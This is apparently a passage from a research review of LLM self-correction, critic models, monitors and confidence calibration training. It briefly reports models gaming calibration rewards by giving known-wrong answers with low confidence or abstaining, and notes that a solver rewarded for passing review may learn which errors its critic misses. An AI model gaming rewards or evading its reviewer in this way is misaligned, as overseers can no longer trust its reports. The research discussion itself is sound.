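Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measure two rates. The *confidence level* (CL) is the share of right answers that are still right after review, and the *critique score* (CS) is the share of wrong answers that become right. If A is the accuracy before review, the accuracy afterwards is

A × CL + (1 − A) × CS.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. When it reviews its answers, it corrects 12 of the 30 wrong ones and changes 9 of the 70 right ones to wrong. CS, the share of wrong answers corrected, is 12/30, or 40%. CL, the share of right answers that stay right, is 61/70, or 87%. The new score is 61 + 12 = 73, a gain of only three points even though 21 answers switched between right and wrong.

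The same rates would have a different effect on a weaker or stronger model:

| Right before review | Spoiled | Repaired | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.4 | 20 | 63.6 |
| 70 | 9 | 12 | 73 |
| 90 | 11.6 | 4 | 82.4 |

At these rates, review lowers accuracy once initial accuracy exceeds about 76%. A model that starts at 90% has nine right answers for every wrong one, so review helps only if the model spoils right answers at less than a ninth of the rate at which it corrects wrong ones. On GSM8K, GPT-4 Turbo kept 96.8% of its right answers and corrected 23.9% of its wrong ones, but its accuracy still fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. Llama 3 8B kept only 91.7% of its right answers, but its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1% because it had more errors to correct and corrected 44.9% of them.

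Changing the prompt mostly trades keeping right answers against correcting wrong ones, much like moving the threshold for withdrawing an answer. Averaged over three tests, Llama 3 8B kept 91% of its right answers and corrected 29% of its wrong ones when the prompt only repeated the question. When the prompt urged it to look for errors, it corrected 49% of its wrong answers but kept only 68% of its right ones. A prompt that urged confidence had the opposite effect.

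The two rates don't correspond to monitoring and control. A low critique score could mean that the model missed its errors, or that it noticed them but found no better answer. Some changes may not involve evaluation, since a model asked the same question again may just sample a different answer. To separate these cases, an experimenter has to record the model's verdict on each answer before the revision and include a condition in which the model answers again without reviewing.

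### Finding an error and fixing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested separately whether models can find mistakes and whether they can fix them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that the model PaLM 2 had written to tasks such as sorting words, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. Human annotators almost always agreed on where it was. The best model, GPT-4, identified the right step or correctly reported no mistake in only 53% of cases. PaLM 2 did so in at most 25%.

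Given the location of the faulty step, a program removed it, had PaLM 2 generate replacements until one differed from the original, and let the model finish the solution from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, and made at most 11% of the right ones wrong. Restarting from a random step corrected only 5% to 22% of the wrong answers.

Tyen and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is finding mistakes. Their comparison supports this, because the same repair procedure worked much better when it was given the mistake's actual location than when it was given a random step. Even with the actual location, however, more than half of the wrong answers on every task remained wrong. The program also made the control decision to delete the step and try again, so PaLM 2 only had to produce a better step.

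Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain why language models have trouble finding mistakes. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models have difficulty locating the error in a student's solution even when they can consult a correct solution.

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models revise when monitoring is perfect. Nineteen models had to revise texts to meet exact requirements, such as a word count. After each draft, a program reported every remaining violation, including how many words to add or remove. Within eight revisions, GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, but the weakest model, Qwen3 1.7B, did so in only 17.4%.

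Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 76% of cases and the larger Qwen3 32B in 56%. When a mid-sized Qwen3 model received requests ranging from cutting 10 words to adding 20, its median change in length was zero. This is a failure of control, because the requests already supplied the monitoring. For the strongest models, acting on feedback is nearly a solved problem when the feedback specifies the exact change, but a model told that a proof is wrong at line 6 has much more to work out.

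### Mistakes in one's own text and in someone else's

A model may fail to correct an error even when it has the knowledge to do so. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the beginning of the model's own reply. In one example, the error was that 1 + 1 is 3. The model corrected the error when it was in the user's message, but when it was in the model's own reply, the model ended the reply without correcting it.

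Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply / accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's accuracy when an error appears in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that reaches the right answer in 60% of cases when the error is the user's and in 21% when the error is its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. In reasoning models, the blind spot was small or negative.

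Tsui also found a direction in the activations of two small models that distinguishes the two positions. Shifting the activations towards the user's side made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies. "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

These results suggest that models can evaluate the answer but fail to start a check. They don't show that models are lenient towards themselves. A model is expected to reply to a user's false statement, but after stating its own answer it usually has nothing more to write. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from the effect of the position in the conversation.

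Most of the errors were also inserted, so the model might never have made them itself. When Tsui presented errors that models had made naturally as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Moving an answer into a new message, as a reflection scaffold does, can therefore help a model correct some errors it missed, but most remained uncorrected in these tests.

### Is a second call a separate meta level?

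A second call to the same model meets several of the requirements for a meta level. It evaluates the finished answer, and its output can make the program stop or revise the answer. A developer can also rewrite the critique prompt to change the evaluation without changing how the model produces its first answer.

The call that reviews an answer draws on the same knowledge as the call that wrote it. A model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will probably give that answer and then approve it. If the model knows the right answer and wrote "Sydney" only because of an unlucky sample, a second call has a good chance of catching the mistake. In Fleming and Daw's terms, the errors of the two evaluations are correlated, and the correlation is strongest for false beliefs stored in the weights. This would help explain why Gemma accepted its own wrong answers more often than plausible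 ones from GPT-4o.

A new prompt also loses information. Unless the program passes on the first call's probabilities or activations, the critic receives only the text and has to work out again whether another answer was almost as likely.

Calling a model more times can improve its answers without any evaluation, so a fair test compares self-review with a method that uses the same number of calls. Huang and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's solutions to GSM8K problems. With nine responses per problem, this debate reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote reached 88.2%. Critique seems to contribute more on tasks judged by preference. Madaan and colleagues found that people preferred Self-Refine's output to all four drafts that ChatGPT produced without feedback.

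The second call also has little resembling a model of the object level. A critic that checks a sum needs to know arithmetic, but it doesn't need to predict how the answering call would behave with a hint or another attempt. Reflexion's notes come somewhat closer, since they record what the actor did and how it failed. Shinn and colleagues compared the notes with a memory that held only the previous attempt, using general-knowledge questions. The notes improved accuracy by eight percentage points more than that memory did, although the experiment still used the correct answers to identify failed attempts.

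## Separate critics and controllers as an added meta level

When a model reviews its own answer, the same weights produce both the answer and the review. Developers can separate the two levels further by training another model as a critic, or by using a small program outside the model to decide whether to stop or try again.

### Kinds of critic

Critics differ in how much information they return. In the invented trace about numbers divisible by 3 or 5, the model added 33 and 20 to get 53 and forgot the overlap. Three kinds of critic could respond to this:

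- A *trained verifier* gives the whole solution one score, such as a 10% chance of being right.
- A *step-by-step reward model* scores each step. It might give the two counts 98% and the sum 5%, which also shows where to restart.
- A *written critique* can explain that the solution counts the multiples of 15 twice, so the solver also learns what to change.

A program can act on a score by comparing it with a threshold. A written critique is more useful for repairs, but someone has to check which of the problems it lists are real.

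OpenAI's CriticGPT was an early critic model that reviewed computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained it from the same starting model as ChatGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs, recorded each bug, and ranked several critiques of the altered program. Because they knew about the bug, they could easily see which critiques had found it. OpenAI then trained a reward model to predict the rankings and used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

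CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who spent about 50 minutes on each program. Critiques with more claims caught more bugs but also invented more. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer. Its performance on naturally occurring bugs is less clear because McAleese and colleagues report that people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, while OpenAI gives the same figure for a comparison with ChatGPT's critiques.

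### Error-catch and false-alarm rates

OpenAI's later code reviewer can read a whole code base and run programs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, accept that it misses some bugs in return for fewer false alarms. They want it to comment only when this value is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

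Suppose catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is then worth making if it has at least a 21% chance of being correct.

The reviewer comments on 36% of the code changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. These figures don't measure how often the reviewer catches errors or raises false alarms, because an author may ignore a correct comment and a missed bug produces no comment.

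Mathematical proofs allow better measurement, because experts can mark each proof as valid or invalid. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) counted a rejection only if the critic's reasons agreed with the experts'. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rejected 55.8% of invalid proofs. The model gpt-oss-120b accepted over 95% of valid proofs but rejected only 32% of invalid ones.

OSVerify, a proof checker from October 2026, divides the critic's work between two agents. As Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, explains, one agent proposes errors and the other checks whether they are real. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) measures how many invalid solutions it rejects when there is a limit on how many valid ones it may wrongly reject. These are results for one configuration on a test set called FirstProof-Eval:

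| Limit on valid solutions wrongly rejected | Invalid solutions rejected by a plain model judge | Invalid solutions rejected by OSVerify |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 5% | 0% | 58% |
| 10% | 43% | 61% |

Even with the loosest limit, OSVerify accepted about four in ten invalid solutions. Liu also describes a number theory paper in which OSVerify, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error that three newer systems had missed over 12 rounds of review. Liu works on these systems and selected the examples, so they show what OSVerify can do but not how often it does it.

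A strict critic's acceptances can be very reliable. In *QED* (2026), a verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed with all 17. With so few acceptances, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 16%. The result also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were valid.

Critics can also catch errors without following the reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested eight monitors with and without access to the correct final answer. With access, the monitors caught many more errors in solutions with wrong final answers, but six of the eight caught fewer errors in solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. They seem to have compared final answers, much as the small arithmetic models compared two written numbers instead of redoing the sum.

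### Which of these critics are a meta level?

By Nelson and Narens's definition, information must flow from the solver to the critic, and influence must flow back.

| Arrangement | Does the critic receive information about the solving? | Can it change the solving? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program records a critic's scores and nothing uses them | Yes | No | A spy |
| A program demands three revisions of every draft | No | Yes | Control without feedback |
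| Two models criticise each other's solutions | Yes, in both directions | Yes, in both directions | Two equals, neither of them meta |
| A verifier picks the best of four finished answers | Yes | No, only what the user sees | Control of the output only |
| A critic reads the reasoning and makes the solver restart | Yes | Yes | A meta level |

The debate between copies of GPT-3.5 that Huang and colleagues tested belongs in the third row. Adding a judge that ends the debate and picks a solution would create a meta level above the debaters. OpenAI's code reviewer comments on code, but the human author decides whether to act on each comment. If the author ignores a comment, the reviewer has monitored the code without controlling what happens to it.

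Training can also weaken the asymmetry. The solver is supposed to have no model of its critic, but a solver rewarded for passing review may learn which errors the critic misses. Trębacz and colleagues watch for this because their code generator and reviewer use the same underlying model.

### Meta-R1: a small model that interrupts a larger one

The system in *Meta-R1* fits the last row of the table. The solver is a reasoning model with 14 or 32 billion parameters, and the meta level is an ordinary chat model with 1.5 or 3 billion. They work in four steps:

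1. *Plan.* The small model lists what the problem gives, what it asks for and any constraints, then rates it easy, medium or hard. The rating determines the style of reasoning and a limit on its length.
2. *Monitor.* As the solver writes, a program calculates the share of keywords in each chunk of text. If the share exceeds a threshold, or if too many chunks have passed without a check, the small model examines the chunk.
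3. *Control.* If the small model finds an error, it writes advice. The program inserts the advice into the solver's reasoning by setting the probability of each of its tokens to 1.
4. *Stop.* At the length limit, the program inserts a sentence announcing that the thinking is finished, and the solver has to answer.

Suppose the threshold is 3% and a 200-token chunk contains eight words such as "wait". These words make up 4% of the chunk, so the small model checks the method for flaws such as going in circles or switching strategy too often.

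With the 3-billion-parameter monitor, average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose from 84.0% to 87.0% for the smaller solver and from 87.4% to 89.5% for the larger one. The smaller solver also used 31% fewer tokens, and the larger one used 24% fewer. The paper's headline gain of "up to 27.3%" is the relative difference between 70% and 55%, where 55% is the result for a rival method that rewards short reasoning.

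The monitoring seems to contribute little. Removing steps 2 and 3 lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on GSM8K and by 0.7 on a harder test. The token savings came from planning and stopping. Because the experiment removed the keyword trigger and the checks together, it also can't show that keywords identify the right moments to check. A fair comparison would make the same number of checks at random moments. *Meta-R1* concludes that small monitors are sufficient because, with the smaller solver, a 7-billion-parameter monitor did no better than the 3-billion one, but one would expect the same result if the quality of the checks hardly mattered.

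### The metacognitive harness

In the system that Cao and colleagues published in May 2026, the model rates itself and a program uses the ratings:

1. Before solving, the model rates from 0 to 1 how strongly it feels that it knows the answer. The prompt forbids any calculation.
2. The model solves the problem, rates its answer from 0 to 1 and gives a short reason for the rating.
3. A classifier converts the two ratings into a decision to stop or retry. The model gets at most four attempts.
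4. On a retry, the model sees its earlier answers, ratings and reasons, but not its earlier reasoning, which might lead it to repeat a mistake.
5. If there are several attempts, a separate call selects one. It sees the reasoning but not the ratings, and may not write a new answer.

The classifier is a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two groups of points, here right and wrong answers plotted by their two ratings. Cao and colleagues fitted it for each model on 100 problems not used in the later tests.

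On an easy programming problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an initial rating of 0.30 but rated its finished program 0.99, so the harness stopped. When asked for the Vietnamese province where a Ming general suffered his first major defeat, the model gave ratings of 0.30 and 0.18. It then named a different province in each of four attempts, and the final call selected the right one.

Nine models attempted the same 100 problems. In all nine, ratings given after attempting a problem separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of at least 0.60, and gpt-oss reached 0.87. Some AUROC scores are fragile. For example, Trinity's score of 0.81 for ratings given before attempting a problem depends on only four right answers out of 100.

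Sonnet 4.6 was the only model whose ratings also passed every calibration check. It had the highest accuracy too, at 58%, which makes calibration easier for a model that tends to give high ratings. A model that always states 60% confidence is almost perfectly calibrated if it is right 58% of the time, but badly overconfident if it is right 4% of the time.

Reasoning length did not consistently follow the ratings. Several open-weight models wrote more when they were confident. Anthropic's models often wrote less when confident, as one would expect if doubt led to more work. The paper's title, *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, is therefore too sweeping for them. Spending little effort on a doubtful problem also isn't always a mistake. In Callaway and colleagues' model of recall, a person should give up early when the memory is probably too weak to retrieve.

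Cao and colleagues then tested Sonnet 4.6 on 1,859 questions covering expert-level science, programming and visual reasoning.

| Method | Accuracy | Average attempts | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Self-Refine | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Longer reasoning, prompted by words such as "Wait" | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 |
| Four attempts, chosen by an external reward model | 49.8% | 4.0 | $1.32 |
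| Four attempts, combined by a language model | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Metacognitive harness | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

### Did the ratings cause the improvement?

The harness did better than methods that made more attempts, so something other than the number of attempts must have helped. But it also differs from them in its prompts, in the feedback it passes to each retry and in how it selects an answer. To isolate the ratings, one has to keep all of this the same and retry at random. Cao and colleagues did so on only 100 questions:

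| Version | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full harness | 47.0% | 37–57% |
| Random retries, same number of attempts | 45.7% | 43–48% |
| Rating after solving only | 45.0% | 35–55% |
| Rating before solving only | 42.0% | 33–52% |
| Retries that see all earlier reasoning | 40.0% | 31–50% |

One attempt at each of these questions scored 44%. The full harness beat random retries by 1.3 points, or about one question in 100, so the experiment can't support Cao and colleagues' conclusion that the gain comes from directing the retries. It doesn't refute that conclusion either, because 100 questions are too few to detect a modest benefit. Running the random version on all 1,859 questions would test it much better.

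The ratings did contain useful information. When the harness stopped after one attempt, that attempt was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% when stopping was random. Stopping at the right time saves money, but it improves accuracy only if the extra attempts go to questions the model can solve on another try. Four attempts produced at least one right answer on just 53% of these questions, so even perfect control could have raised accuracy by only nine points.

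Cao and colleagues point out that the harness helped most when the model was unsure. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on questions where the model's first confidence rating was low and from 36% to 55% where it was medium, but fell slightly, from 67% to 64%, where it was high. However, there were also more errors to fix when confidence was low. In the low and medium groups, the net gain was about 30% of the initial errors, so low confidence doesn't seem to identify errors that are especially easy to fix.

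The ratings vary far less between attempts at one problem than between problems, so they were little help in choosing an answer. Choosing the highest-rated of four attempts scored 44%, no better than a single attempt. The final call is therefore not given the ratings.

### When critic and solver make the same mistake

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) studied 37 models as solvers and critics. It measures a critic's value as the accuracy of the answers the critic accepts minus the solver's overall accuracy. For example, if a solver is right on 60 of 100 questions, a critic that accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones passes 54 right and 16 wrong. The accepted answers are then 77% accurate, a gain of 17 points. If the critic shares the solver's misconceptions and accepts 80% of the wrong answers, the gain is only 3 points.

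Critics from a different model family gave the largest gains, and models checking their own answers gave the smallest. Stronger solvers were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, perhaps partly because they had already checked them. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but only 1% to 2% of Llama 3's, so another check may add little. Checking also helped more with mathematics and logic than with factual questions, where a critic needs much the same knowledge as the solver.

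A different family is no guarantee of independence, though. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same fixed claims. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36, both accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. In the experiment, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading the models' activations, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, shared errors rose slightly.

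The two studies are compatible because Lu and colleagues compared critics that had written the answer, or resembled the model that wrote it, with critics that did neither, while Gorbett and colleagues' models judged claims that neither model had written. Using a critic from a different model family helps keep a solver from approving its own mistakes, but accuracy may matter more when choosing between two outside critics. The external reward model in Cao and colleagues' comparison was separate from the solver, yet it raised accuracy by only 1.5 points and lowered it on visual problems, even though at least one of the four attempts was right for 60.5% of the questions.

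Errors that the critic shares with the generator are hard to notice in use because the critic does not object to them. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI tools for economic theory, warns that a flawed lemma accepted by both proposer and verifier would pass undetected. More critics can reduce the problem, but *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) finds that this takes a lot of compute, since every added verifier requires another call for each question.

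### What the extra control costs, and who gets the credit

The harness costs $0.49 more per question than a single attempt, or about $5.70 per additional right answer. Self-Refine costs about $4 per additional right answer but produces fewer of them, and combining four attempts costs about $21. These comparisons are rough, since Self-Refine's reported cost on the expert-level questions is lower than that of a single attempt, even though it made 1.7 attempts on average.

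Cao and colleagues take the result as a sign that strong models already have metacognitive ability and need a harness to act on it. One could equally credit the whole system, since only its performance matters to someone who needs a result such as a proof. Liu defines an agent as a model plus its harness, and reports that GPT-6 Astra failed to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture even with expert guidance, while a team of agents running on the same model succeeded in 20 hours.

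To judge whether a model has a meta level, we have to divide the credit for any improvement between the model and its harness. The two are like a student and her tutor. The student rates her answers, and the tutor, who has seen 100 of her past ratings, decides when she should try again. If she scores higher with the tutor, her ratings may have been useful, but she hasn't shown that she can decide for herself when to try again. If a tutor who ignored the ratings would have helped almost as much, as the small experiment with random retries suggests, then even her monitoring deserves little of the credit.

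## Training and deployed models: can monitoring and control be changed independently?

Unlike harnesses and critics, which change what surrounds a model, training changes the model itself, so it offers a practical test of whether monitoring and control are separable. If training improves a model's confidence signal without changing its choices, or changes its choices without changing the signal, then monitoring and control can be changed independently, however the network implements them.

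### Rewarding honest confidence

Many reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning with a binary reward: 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This gives a model no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence q, between 0 and 1, after each answer, and subtracted a Brier penalty:

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

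Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. A model that states 70% gets a reward of 0.91 if the answer is right and −0.49 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.49. The average falls to 0.40 if the model states 100%, and to 0.45 if it states 50%. In general, if the true chance is p and the model states q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q equals p, where it is p², so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

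Other rewards for honest confidence lack that second property. Under the Brier penalty alone, a model gets a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier penalty in the formula, the same strategy scores better than an honest attempt whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found models exploiting rewards of this kind. Their accuracy mostly fell, and they generally abstained more as it did, because an abstention counted as a wrong answer that they could give with low confidence. Someone who saw only the increase in abstentions could easily mistake it for caution.

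Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of those paragraphs, so the model often lacked information it needed.

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC of stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
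| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

A model that stated 100% confidence every time would produce the same figures as the binary-reward version. The two trained versions answer about equally well, but only one gives informative confidence ratings, so training can change stated confidence without changing how well the model answers.

RLCR may not have given the model any new information about its errors, and may mostly have taught it to report what its network already represented. In the binary-reward version, the average probability of the answer's tokens already separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.72. This explanation fits the mathematics results less well, because token probabilities there had an AUROC of only 0.52, while RLCR's stated confidence reached 0.67.

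### Did better confidence lead to better decisions?

To test whether the ratings were useful, Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence. This was more accurate than a plain majority vote, but a program, rather than the model, did the weighting.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, also used an outside rule, which kept an RLCR-trained model's answer if the model's confidence reached a target and otherwise replaced it with an abstention. Targets ranged from 0% to 90%. A right answer added 1 minus the target to the score, and a wrong one subtracted the target. Over eight tests, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.235 with RLCR and the rule, compared with 0.167 after binary-reward training. Better monitoring made better decisions possible, but neither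 study shows that the model itself declines or re-checks more when it is unsure.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested how much a better confidence signal helps by changing only that signal. They kept Qwen3-14B's answers to factual questions fixed, and a program showed an answer only if its estimated chance of being right exceeded a threshold of 65% or 85%. The estimate came from either the model's own recalibrated P(True) or a selector trained on 8,000 of the model's answers.

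With the selector, the system answered 30.9% of TriviaQA questions instead of 20.2%, and the error rate among those answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. Lowering the threshold would normally raise both figures, so the monitoring signal must have improved. The selector didn't transfer well to Natural Questions, where it beat P(True) but still scored worse than never answering. Terven and colleagues also tried training the answering model to abstain and found no consistent gain, but each run used only 504 questions.

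### Why guessing pays

A model can also have good monitoring but be trained with a reward that gives it no reason to use it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that developers optimise models for tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model asked for a stranger's birthday has about one chance in 365 of earning a point if it guesses, and none if it admits ignorance.

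A penalty for wrong answers changes this. The rule that applied to Koriat and Goldsmith's students applies here too: if a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses p and abstaining earns 0, a model with confidence q should answer when

q > p/(1 + p).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer if confidence exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

(Kalai and colleagues give 2 as the penalty for a 75% threshold, but their own formula gives 3.)

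Kalai and colleagues propose changing the incentive by stating the threshold and the penalty in test instructions, so that one model can adapt to any threshold. They argue from incentives and don't test whether models trained under such scoring would learn to adapt.

### Training a model to follow a stated threshold

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o and three other models followed a stated threshold without special training, though with large biases. He et al. tried to train this skill directly. An earlier attempt by Wu et al. had failed because their model abstained about equally often whatever the target.

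He et al. trace the failure to how the training algorithm normalizes rewards. For each question, the algorithm samples several responses, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If half the responses are right and half are wrong, the rewards are 1 and −1 with a 50% target, and 1 and −9 with a 90% target. Subtracting the average gives ±1 and ±5, respectively, but dividing by the standard deviation turns both into ±1. The larger penalty then has no effect on what the model learns.

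Their method, RLEC, omits the division. During training, it also gradually scales down the rewards and penalties for high targets, where the penalties would otherwise become very large. Both shrink by the same factor, so the break-even confidence stays the same.

When the target rose from 10% to 90%, the 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. When the model had to answer every question, it was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 58.2% after ordinary training. RLEC therefore changed when the model chose to answer, with little effect on its ability to answer correctly.

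The results for a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, suggest that control can change even where monitoring is poor. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of obscure facts, the model got 8.3% of questions right when it had to answer all of them. With RLEC it scored much better than the ordinary version (−0.13 against −0.31) because it declined far more often. But the published figures imply that, averaged over the targets, only about 9% of the answers it still gave were right, so its refusals were almost unrelated to correctness. On competition mathematics, by contrast, raising the target for the smaller model at first removed many wrong answers and hardly any right ones.

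RLEC may also have improved the signal. He and colleagues didn't measure the model's confidence separately from its choices, so they can't rule this out. They did find that RLEC and RLCR made similar numbers of errors when they answered the same share of questions. The main difference was that RLEC could be made to answer fewer questions.

This kind of training can also fail. If every sampled response to a question is an abstention, all of them earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question, so a model that starts refusing everything may continue to do so. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents this collapse as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal.

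### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

Training for better answers can make control worse. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, along with ordinary ones. For example, one user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Asking for clarification or pointing out the problem counted as abstaining.

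Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even on mathematics and science questions with missing information. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. Tülu 3's developers released a version of the model after each stage of training. The early stages mostly improved abstention, but the final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, reduced it. This is what one would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument.

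The models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning traces before giving a definite final answer, so the fault seems to lie in control. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable and still fail to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues also raised abstention with a system prompt that described when not to answer, and the models seldom abstained when they should have answered.

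The doubt in the traces is weaker evidence than it appears. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted it as abstaining, they wrongly marked more answerable questions as abstentions, particularly for a model trained to write "Wait". Some of this doubt may be habit, like the backtracking that models learn in reasoning training. Noticing that a question omits the dog's weight is also a different skill from judging whether one's own answer is right, and a model could be good at only one.

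### Training a model to revise

Control includes correcting an answer as well as abstaining. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used a method called SCoRe to train Gemini models to review and correct their answers without outside feedback.

Simply rewarding a right answer on the second attempt mostly taught the model to keep its first answer. A model can get that reward by correcting a wrong first answer or by getting the first answer right and repeating it, and the latter is easier to learn. SCoRe therefore begins by training the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's. It then trains both attempts, with a bonus for changing a wrong answer to a right one and a penalty for the reverse.

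| Task and version | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, original | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Mathematics, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Programming, original | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| Programming, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

The last two columns are shares of all problems. On mathematics, revision went from lowering accuracy by 11.2 points to raising it by 4.4. Nearly all of that improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. A model that always repeated its first answer would also avoid the loss, so only the 4.4-point gain requires useful corrections.

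The programming results separate answering from reviewing more clearly. First attempts got slightly worse, while the share of repaired programs nearly doubled. The reverse happened in mathematics, where training on single attempts raised first-attempt accuracy to 61.8%, but a review then lowered it to 59.4%. These results don't separate monitoring from control, because Kumar and colleagues didn't record whether the model judged its first answer wrong before revising it.

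### Declined answers in current models

For the strongest current models, the public evidence consists mostly of totals. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an independent test of factual knowledge, counts right, wrong and declined answers separately. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so declining to answer doesn't change the score. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't right.

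Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its highest effort setting, with 79% of questions answered correctly and a net score of 67. It got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered about 9%, which works out to a hallucination rate of 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, has a rate of 4%. Its net score is no higher than the third-placed 64, so it answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly and declined or only partly answered roughly a third or more. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, so a low rate evidently doesn't require much knowledge.

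Models can also reach similar net scores with different mixes of right and wrong answers. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, Claude 4.1 Opus came first mainly because it gave few wrong answers, while GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 followed closely because they gave more right ones.

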